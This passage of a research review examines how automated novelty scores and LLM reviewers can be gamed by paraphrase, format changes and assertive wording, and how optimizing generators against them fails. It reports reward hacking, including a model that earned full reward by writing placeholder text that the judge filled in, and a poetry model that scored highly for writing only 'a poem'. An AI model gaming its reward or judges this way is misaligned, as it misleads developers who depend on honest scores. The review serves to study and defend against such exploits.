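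Each feature's score is the average over its questions. The feature scores are not combined into an overall score, so a reader can see which features are novel. One story, about an alien botanist who hides in the Amazon in a spaceship disguised as a tree, scored 0.85 for characters and 0.73 for plot but only 0.34 for setting. The low setting score makes sense because the prompt had asked for a rainforest.

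A paraphrase may change every sentence without changing who the main character is or how the conflict ends. Slight wording differences between otherwise interchangeable answers also aren't supposed to affect the similarity rating.

To test the method, the researchers had a model change one feature at a time in 100 stories while keeping the others as constant as possible. They also made three paraphrases of each story. The table compares the effect of changing the plot with the effect of paraphrasing. Each figure is the average change in a score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so it shows how consistently the score moved.

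| Score | New plot | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| *GENIE*, plot score | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Average cosine distance from the pool | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Creativity Index, based on *n*-grams | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench, which groups similar answers | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Compression ratio | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| LitBench, trained on readers' preferences | −0.33 | −0.94 |

Every score except *GENIE*'s changed more consistently with new wording than with a new plot. The compression ratio, which measures how much a text repeats strings from the other texts, hardly changed with new plots. LitBench's scores fell after both kinds of edit, probably because the edited stories were less pleasant to read.

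The researchers still class average cosine distance as robust to paraphrase, because rewording changed it by only about 0.01, which is small compared with the normal spread of scores. But new plots changed the score by about the same amount, so it was stable partly because it didn't respond much to content either.

This result is compatible with the larger effect in the mathematics test. Zhou and colleagues measured how far a text moved from its own original, while this score measures the average distance from stories by other models. A paraphrase can move away from its source without moving away from other texts. Rewording therefore raises a candidate's score most when the source is in the pool, which is when a low score is most needed.

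The plot edits used to test *GENIE* often changed other parts of the story too, and annotators judged only 22% of them minimally invasive. This makes it hard to attribute the score's whole response to the plot. The method also needs a lot of computation, taking about a minute on two graphics processors to score one story against a pool of 50. The researchers tested it only on stories and warn that it has not been validated for scientific writing or argumentative essays.

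### Changes of format

Computer programs are useful for testing changes of format, because a programmer can alter the layout without changing what the program does. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, score a program's novelty by its difference from a baseline program or from the programs it combines. For programs *u* and *v*,

novelty(*u*, *v*) = cosine distance(*u*, *v*) + 1 − (4-grams found in both / 4-grams found in either)

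where a 4-gram is a run of four characters. The second part is there to penalize near-copies with only light edits to the text.

The researchers measured how far four harmless edits moved a program's embedding. For comparison, the embeddings of programs that three different models wrote for the same problems were 0.0813 apart on average.

| Edit | Distance from original | Share of the distance between models |
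|---|---|---|
| Renaming one variable | 0.0008 | 1% |
| Changing only the formatting | 0.0045 | 6% |
| Adding a short comment | 0.0075 | 9% |
| Adding longer comments | 0.0333 | 41% |

Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Adding the longer comments expanded the text from 184 to 801 characters and shifted the embedding by 41% of the average distance between programs by different models. The researchers describe the embedding signal as stable under such edits, partly because a distance of 0.0333 is only 1.67% of the possible range from 0 to 2. But real programs for the same problem differ by only a small part of that range, and the researchers leave out the longer comments when they compare the edits with the distance between models.

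This weakness would be easy to fix for code. The researchers already remove comments before calculating the 4-gram part, and they could do the same before computing the embedding. It would be harder to fix for essays, because no simple rule separates an essay's argument from its framing and examples.

They also found that normalizing the creativity score moved no model by more than one place in the rankings. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, because small effects can cancel out or affect all models equally, but it is little evidence of whether comments raised a single program's score.

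Some *GENIE* edits come closer to a change of format in prose by retelling a story in another style, for instance as overlapping fragments of oral history. *GENIE* excluded versions that had turned into logs, reports or poems. Even so, the new styles raised the average cosine distance from 0.34 to 0.39, while new plots left it at 0.34.

Format can also affect LLM judges. GPT-5.4 became less accurate when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote abstracts as short plans, and how much less depended on the prompt. For a prior-art check, the greatest risk may be that the new format leaves out useful material, such as the reference list that Afzal and colleagues' search relies on.

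### Added claims of novelty

An author can call an idea new in a few words, which should hardly affect an embedding of the whole paper, but an LLM judge may take the claim as evidence. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, by Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall, examines this in the abstracts of 99,245 journal articles. They listed 282 three-word phrases that indicate a novelty claim, such as "a novel approach" and "the first time", and found at least one in about 17.5% of the abstracts.

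GPT-5 mini used only titles and abstracts to rate articles separately for originality, significance and rigour on a scale from 1 to 4. In health and life sciences, articles with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality than articles without one, but only 0.002 higher for rigour. In the social sciences, the originality gap was 0.133. Originality had the largest gap of the three qualities in 30 of 34 fields. The other four fields were in the arts and humanities, where very few abstracts contained a novelty phrase.

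Kousha and Thelwall stress that this doesn't show that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers whose papers are more original have more reason to call them original, so a good judge would also score abstracts with these phrases higher. Abstracts with "report the first" scored 0.348 points higher for originality than other abstracts that claimed novelty, while those with "the first time" scored only 0.106 higher. Both phrases claim priority, so the subject or content of the papers probably explains some of the difference. But the judge couldn't check any of the claims against the full article.

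In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how wording alone affects scores, using 120 ICLR submissions of widely varying quality. Two language models rewrote each paper with more assertive or more cautious claims of novelty, and five LLM reviewers rated the results from 1 to 10. Assertive claims raised the overall score by an average of 0.187 points, and cautious ones lowered it by 0.353.

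Modest wording therefore lowered the average score by more than assertive wording raised it. Using simpler or more sophisticated language changed the score by less than 0.02 points. Giving the contributions more prominence raised it by 0.192, about as much as the assertive claims did. The effects varied between reviewers. The rewriting models also had considerable freedom to reorganize the text and change how results were presented, so some of the changes in score may reflect more than tone.

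The rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed less of each paper but still had a clear effect. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, such as "appears" or "tend to", compared with 0.8 in the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%, and the rest tied. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one. The other five reviewers also favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3:1 to 6:1.

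Hedging can change the strength of a claim, so a reviewer could reasonably give the hesitant paper a somewhat lower rating, but it shouldn't make the central idea any less novel. The two experiments show that tone can change an overall verdict, but neither reports a separate effect on originality ratings. Kousha and Thelwall show that novelty phrases are associated with higher originality ratings. The phrases probably have some effect on those ratings, but these studies don't measure its size.

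Even ordinary rephrasing can raise scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment from *Gaming AI-assisted peer reviews poses new risks to the scientific community* (2026) on 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. LLM reviewers' ratings rose when the abstracts were rephrased, and also when the abstracts emphasized novelty or exaggerated the results. Rewording can also lower scores, as it did for LitBench's paraphrased stories, presumably when it makes the prose worse.

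A prior-art check should be less sensitive to wording, since claiming that an idea is new doesn't remove earlier papers from the index. But the model that compares the texts still reads the author's wording, and it may accept such claims unless its instructions tell it to verify them, as those by Afzal and colleagues do.

### An old idea in another field's vocabulary

None of these experiments rewrites a scholarly argument in another field's vocabulary. The closest evidence again comes from *GENIE*, whose edits included moving a story to a different place or time, such as from a grocery store to a river barge market in an alternate nineteenth century. Most of these setting edits left the rest of the story largely intact. The average cosine distance rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the setting changed but the plot didn't, and stayed at 0.34 when the plot changed but the setting didn't.

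A new setting is a real change to a story, so the rise in distance was reasonable. But if a new setting also raises the distance for arguments, the role-blind proposal would score as more novel than it is, because it takes Rawls's reasoning and changes the setting. The effect could be larger than in the stories because the proposal's engineering vocabulary would also change which texts are closest to it.

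*GENIE*'s questions might not solve this. Suppose one question asks what the people choosing the rules don't know. For the proposal, the answer is their future role, and for Rawls it is their class, talents and aims in life. A model that compares these answers without the surrounding argument could easily rate them as different. Broader questions, such as whether the choosers know how the rules will affect them personally, might reveal the match but would also make many unrelated arguments look alike.

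Prior-art checks can detect disguised ideas if the pool they search includes the source. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the checks caught nearly all the disguised proposals when the pool was small, but ClaimNov missed more of them when it was larger. Searching the whole literature would be harder still, especially if the source was in another field.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found that uncredited reuse was common in research documents written by AI systems. They asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 such documents and earlier work, rather than rate novelty. The experts found that 24% of the documents were either paraphrased from existing work, with a method that matched the source step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases.

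The systems' built-in plagiarism checks had let these documents through. In separate controlled experiments, automatic detectors were also inadequate at catching plagiarized ideas. The experts' instructions may have helped them, because someone told to look for a source will search more persistently than someone asked for a rating. The true share could be higher than 24%, since the experts could identify only sources they knew or found.

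### Four edits and three kinds of score

In the table below, "measured" means researchers made the edit, or one close to it, and recorded the effect. "Reasoned" means the entry is an inference from how the scores work or from related evidence.

| Edit | Distance score | Prior-art check | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Measured: rewritten solutions were about half as far from their originals as different solutions were; light edits had almost no effect | Measured: most checks caught nearly all disguised proposals when a small pool contained the source | Measured: overall ratings rose for rejected papers, while preference scores fell for stories |
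| Change of format | Measured: very small for code layout, larger for long comments and restyled stories | Reasoned: the comparison should change little, but the search may get worse if the references are lost | Measured: accuracy fell by an amount that depended on the prompt |
| Added claims of novelty | Reasoned: almost no effect, because few words change | Reasoned: the search should find much the same papers, but the claims may sway the comparison | Measured for overall scores; for originality, only a correlation |
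| Another field's vocabulary | Reasoned: probably a large increase, since new settings had a clear effect on stories | Reasoned: the search will probably miss the source | Reasoned: depends on whether the model recognizes the idea and whether its instructions reward a new application |

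## What happens when a generator is optimized for the score

The rewording experiments tested edits that researchers had chosen in advance. A generator optimized for a score tries many outputs and keeps those that score well, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

Developers optimize generators for the score in three main ways. Selection leaves the generator unchanged. The generator writes many ideas, and a program keeps those with the highest scores. Revision uses the score as feedback, either to rewrite a single idea or to improve the instructions the generator follows for every idea. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

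*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that all three methods can exploit the same flaw in a scorer. If the scorer gives too much credit for length, selection keeps long answers, revision adds an instruction to elaborate, and training makes the model wordier. A bad selection affects only one output, while a bad instruction or a change to the model affects every later output, though a person can read the instructions and remove a bad one.

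### The best of a hundred ideas

With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much selection helps. Let *S* be an idea's score and *T* its true novelty, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. If their correlation is *r*, then

*T* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

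where *E* stands for everything that affects novelty but not the score. *E* has an average of 0 and is independent of *S*, so an idea's high score tells us nothing about its *E*. On average, therefore,

*T* of the chosen idea = *r* × *S* of the chosen idea

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If *r* = 0.4, the idea with that score is only about 1.0 standard deviation more novel than average. A perfect judge could do as well by choosing from four ideas.

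This gain is still useful, but the score overstates it by a factor of 2.5, even though nobody has tried to game the score. A developer who measures only the score should expect novelty to rise by less.

In studies with human experts, judges' correlations ranged from 0.35 or less to 0.68, so 0.4 is a plausible value. But the formula uses the correlation within the set of competing ideas, which may be lower if they all answer the same research question and differ little in true novelty.

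### Why the real gain may be smaller

The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same, but a generator may raise the score without adding novelty. Suppose that everything in the score unrelated to novelty comes from wording. If the generator varies its wording twice as much but its ideas no more, *r* falls from 0.40 to 0.21. The highest-scoring of 100 ideas is then only about 0.53 standard deviations more novel than average.

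A rare exploit can do more damage. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the top score, but these outputs are average in novelty. The more outputs the program tries, the more likely it is to pick one with the trick. The table shows the effect for *r* = 0.4, with gains in standard deviations.

| Ideas tried | Novelty gain without the exploit | Chance of picking the exploit | Novelty gain with the exploit |
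|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 63% | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Trying more ideas helps at first, then makes the result worse while the score keeps rising.

A flawed score doesn't always cause such a decline. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Errors matter when they favor some outputs over others and the generator can produce the favored ones.

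Selecting the best of *n* outputs can return only what the original model might have written. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far a method shifts a model's outputs. It is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new outputs. For the best of *n*, it is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for *n* = 100. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. But Wahi warns against ranking methods by risk using only the size of the shift, because a small shift may be enough to reach an exploit close to the model's normal behavior.

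Some training methods also magnify small differences in score. The method that Zhou and colleagues use compares several outputs for the same prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four proposals contain the same old idea and three of them score 0.30. If odd wording raises the fourth to 0.31, its advantage is as large as if a new idea had raised it to 0.90, so training reinforces the odd wording as strongly as it would have reinforced the new idea.

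Wahi also describes a production system in which an edit to the instructions raised an LLM judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The edit made the system use vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The judge wasn't scoring novelty, but revision could exploit a novelty judge in a similar way. If a judge commented that the role-blind proposal was too close to Rawls, the generator could produce a different argument or just remove the phrases that made the connection obvious.

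### Training with novelty rewards

Three training projects show what novelty rewards can do. None of them reports expert ratings of novelty before and after training, so readers have to judge the gains by other evidence.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, reward outputs that are surprising but still suit the request. In its basic form, their reward for an output *x* written in response to a request *z* is

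reward = log *p*(*z* | *x*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*)

with each term averaged over the words it covers. The second part rewards text that the original model finds improbable, much as perplexity would. The first part is supposed to keep the output relevant, and is higher when the original model could easily guess the request from the output.

NoveltyBench sorts ten answers to the same prompt into groups of equivalent answers and counts the groups. After Llama 3.2 3B was trained with this reward, its average count rose from 4.31 to 8.71, while a measure of quality hardly changed (3.90 before, 3.89 after). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the count rose only from 3.62 to 4.52.

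The count measures variety among a model's own answers and doesn't compare them with earlier work. The researchers read the answers and found that training had mainly changed their form. The sentences followed more varied templates, but their content was often similar. Some answers did cover a wider range of subjects.

Their results on mathematics problems are similar. On one test set, training with this reward alone raised a measure of variety in word sequences from 2.007 to 2.051, while an embedding-based measure of variety in meaning barely changed, from 0.6402 to 0.6403. The second measure mostly compares answers to different problems, so it could miss a change of approach. But the researchers also read the solutions and found them highly similar to those from before training.

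The reward did reduce copying. When asked for a happy sonnet, the original Llama 3 8B had reproduced Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow" almost in full. On the poetry prompts used in training, the model's longest match with a collection of about 84,000 published poems fell from 149 tokens before training to 8 afterward. Of the three projects, this one comes closest to showing that rewording raised the score, but nobody has measured how much of the gain human readers would consider original.

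Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a system to write research proposals. It starts from the title of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and takes up to five steps, such as searching the literature, simulating a debate or challenging a common assumption. GPT-4.1 then splits the finished proposal into separate ideas and scores them:

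reward = (precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3

Precedence is the average distance between the ideas and prior work, measured by comparing each idea with one retrieved paper. Relevance is also an average, while feasibility is the score of the least feasible part of the plan.

GPT-5.1 evaluated the system by comparing its proposals with reference proposals for the same projects and picking the more original one in each pair. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters won 2.5% of these comparisons, and the trained system won 56.3%. With 14 billion parameters, the share rose from 2.5% for the untrained model to 68.7% for the trained system. Giving the untrained 8-billion-parameter model the same tools raised its share only to 4.3%, so most of the gain came from training.

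Two researchers also judged 33 comparisons, and GPT-5.1's verdicts on originality matched 72.4% of theirs. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers preferred the trained system's proposals, so this agreement doesn't show whether they also saw the gain. The 33 comparisons also included proposals from the untrained model and GPT-4.1. If these were easy to reject, they would have raised the agreement without showing that the judge was reliable on the trained system's proposals.

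Kargupta and colleagues also trained a version with extra rewards for steps that opened a new direction or contributed to the final proposal. Its originality win rate was higher, at 61.6%, but its predicted citation impact was lower. For a project on online video lectures, it proposed "Progressive Content Enactors", virtual agents that make deliberate mistakes for students to find and correct. The researchers call this the most novel of the four proposals they compared, but they also say it mirrors well-established ideas such as productive failure and contains unverifiable statistics. This is only one example, but like the role-blind proposal, it gives a known idea a new name and setting.

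Zhou and colleagues had a firmer check because they could compare the model's solutions with correct answers kept out of training. Their reward is between 0.5 and 1 for solutions with the most common answer and between −1 and −0.5 for the others. Embedding distance determines only where a solution falls within its range.

On problems from the 2024 AIME, including the novelty part of the reward raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 27.0% to 43.2%, and accuracy on a single attempt from 12.1% to 19.0%. These figures measure whether the model's answers were correct, not whether its solutions were new to mathematics. In another run, the share of correct pairs that used different approaches doubled during training, but there were only 25 correct pairs to compare at the start and 51 at the end.

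In a more direct test, experts would rate ideas the same generator produced before and after training on a novelty score, without knowing which were which. If the score rose much more than the ratings, the difference would show how much of the improvement was illusory.

### Full marks for a blank answer

The most striking failure comes from *Debate as Reward*, which trained a model to answer research questions taken from recent conference papers. An LLM judge received the question, the model's idea and the abstract of the original paper. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's and 0 if it didn't, so the reward measured agreement with the paper rather than novelty.

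In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh, but the ideas hadn't improved. The model had learned to write placeholder text such as "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. The judge used the abstract to fill in the missing idea, then rewarded the match between its own idea and the abstract. The researchers discovered this by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1, and they changed the judge to stop it.

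The model exploited a judge that matched ideas rather than one that scored novelty, and it did not do so by rewording. The case therefore isn't evidence that novelty rewards lead to rewording, but it does show that training can lead a model to exploit a flaw quite unlike the ones the designers were worried about. A novelty judge might have a related weakness if it filled in the missing details of a vague proposal and then graded the completed version.

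The project also had experts rate ideas for 30 open research questions. Ideas from the final trained model averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model. But the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and picked the one it rated most novel, so selection may explain part of the difference. The model was rewarded for matching published ideas, so these results don't show that training on a novelty score would raise expert-rated novelty.

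### Which scores are easiest to exploit

To find a more reliable judge, the same researchers collected 177 generated ideas, including some from runs in which the model had exploited the reward. Seven experts decided whether each idea matched its target paper. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded ideas that the experts considered matches, and recall is the share of all the experts' matches that were rewarded.

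| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Keyword overlap | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Checklist of required elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One LLM judge | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Novelty judgment in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two LLM analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Embedding similarity had the lowest precision by a wide margin, meaning that it mistook different ideas for the same one. This finding applies only partly to novelty scores, because a reworded old idea gets a high novelty score when embeddings make the opposite error and treat it as different from the original.

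The last method's perfect precision is also less certain than it looks. The reported figures imply that it rewarded only about 17 ideas in each test run. Even with no mistakes in 17 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 16%. The researchers tried more than 50 prompting strategies on these examples, so this one may have won partly because it happened to suit them.

A distance score with no other safeguard is probably the easiest kind to exploit. Unusual wording or off-topic text may move the embedding enough to raise the score, so the generator doesn't have to hide a source or persuade a judge. An LLM judge can reject obvious nonsense, but tone and vocabulary can influence its verdict, and it may not recognize that an idea is old.

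A prior-art check should be harder to exploit when its search finds the source of an old idea, because the generator then has to change the idea or cause the comparison to miss the match. But optimization would favor old ideas whose sources the search doesn't find. If the check relies on the candidate's references, a generator could also weaken it by leaving out the closest ones. None of these studies optimized a generator against both LLM judges and prior-art checks under the same conditions, so there is no good basis for saying which is harder to exploit.

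### Evidence for the defences

A quality gate requires an output to pass another test before its novelty counts. Zhou and colleagues show what can happen when the gate fails. They strengthened the novelty reward and kept the rest of the formula the same. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Strength of novelty reward | MATH, one attempt | 2024 AIME, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
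| 0 | 79.3 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 79.8 | 43.2 |
| 1.0 | 77.4 | 35.7 |
| 1.5 | 59.6 | 24.0 |
| 2.0 | 36.4 | 16.4 |

Up to a strength of 1.0, every solution with the most common answer earned more than any solution without it. At 1.5 the two ranges met. At 2.0 they overlapped, so a very unusual solution with a different answer could earn more than an ordinary one with the common answer. Most of the accuracy loss came after the gate stopped working, although results had already started to fall at 1.0.

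Research proposals have no equivalent of a correct answer, so their gate would usually be another LLM judge. That judge could reject nonsense, but a quality gate doesn't test whether an idea is old. The role-blind proposal makes sense and might be useful, so it would probably pass.

Another defence is to penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior:

training objective = reward − *β* × KL divergence from the original model

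where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the NoveltyBench experiment with Llama, Franceschelli and Musolesi found that the penalty lowered the count of distinct answers from 8.71 to 7.13 but raised quality from 3.89 to 4.88. It made little difference for Qwen. In the poetry experiment, Llama 3 8B's score for following the required line structure had fallen from 0.36 to 0.08 during training without the penalty, but it fell only to 0.30 with it. Without the penalty, the model once wrote nothing but "a poem" and received one of the highest scores, presumably because the request was easy to guess from it. Such tricks were rarer with the penalty.

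The penalty can discourage good new ideas as well as tricks, since both may be improbable under the original model. A paraphrase may also avoid most of the penalty by staying close to the model's usual style. We can't tell from the placeholder failure whether a penalty would have helped, because the training settings listed in *Debate as Reward* set it to zero.

Combining novelty with other qualities in one score has a similar purpose, but the result depends on how they are balanced. When Franceschelli and Musolesi left out an adjustment that kept the two parts of their reward on a similar scale, originality dominated and the poems had more repetition and bad grammar. Averaging also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Under the reward of Kargupta and colleagues, a proposal scoring 5 for precedence, 2 for feasibility and 5 for relevance would earn the same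 as one scoring 4 on all three. An old idea can still earn some reward for being feasible and relevant.

Evaluating with a different judge can reveal whether a generator has only learned the training judge's quirks. Kargupta and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 and evaluated with GPT-5.1, so their gain at least carried over to a second model. GPT-5.1 had also written the reference proposals, so any preference for its own writing would have worked against the trained system. But both judges came from OpenAI and compared ideas with papers from an arXiv search. If the search missed a philosophical source, that source would be missing from both judges' comparisons.

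A separate score can share a weakness with the reward even if it works quite differently. Franceschelli and Musolesi did not use NoveltyBench in their reward, yet its count doubled for Llama while much of the change was in form. In the *GENIE* tests, NoveltyBench responded more consistently to paraphrases than to new plots, so it was a poor choice for checking whether the outputs differed in more than form.

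Comparing individual claims makes it harder to hide an old idea behind fluent text. In an early version of the judge for *Debate as Reward*, removing the analyst that broke ideas into their methodological parts cut precision to 0.78. But splitting an idea into parts isn't enough. The checklist method did worse than a single judge, partly because it could reward outputs that met only some of the requirements.

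Averaging scores over claims also rewards padding. If an old central idea scores 1 out of 5 and three minor additions score 4 each, the average is 3.25. Using the lowest score would remove the incentive to pad but would penalize good research that builds on known ideas. A better rule would give the central claim more weight, but a program would then have to identify that claim correctly.

Expert audits can catch problems that no one has programmed a judge to look for, as they did with the placeholders. They work best on the highest-scoring outputs, where optimization concentrates the exploits. If 10% of those outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. But if the experts recognize only one exploit in five, their chance of finding any in the sample falls to 45%.

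Anyone can recognize a placeholder, but only someone who knows or finds Rawls's work would catch the role-blind proposal. Auditors therefore need time to search for sources, and some auditors should come from other fields. Auditors are also the only defence here that could plausibly detect an idea whose source is missing from every index the programs search.

### Publishing the method or protecting it

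Human authors can optimize for a score too. Demes notes that if OpenAlex published its full method, others could check the score, but it would also be easier to write papers to suit it. One option he raises is to score past papers once and publish the results as a fixed file, rather than score new papers as they appear. Nobody could rewrite those past papers to raise their scores, but funders would have no scores for the newest research.

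Keeping the scoring method secret may offer less protection than it seems to. An author who could submit unlimited drafts could write 100 abstracts and keep the highest-scoring one without knowing how the program works. Restricting the scoring of unpublished drafts could therefore matter more than hiding the method.

OpenAlex also has to choose between commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models would keep the scores reproducible for longer, but if OpenAlex also published the full method, authors could test as many drafts as they liked on their own computers. The written justifications help readers check a score, but authors can also use them to work out what to change.

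According to Demes, the Jülich team thinks a score people could game would be worse than no score. OpenAlex asked potential users for their views until November 13, 2026, including what safeguards they would want before it introduced a score. A possible compromise is to publish the method and the scores of past papers, then regularly collect private expert ratings for a sample of new papers. If the score agreed less well with experts on papers written after its release, authors might have started writing to raise their scores.
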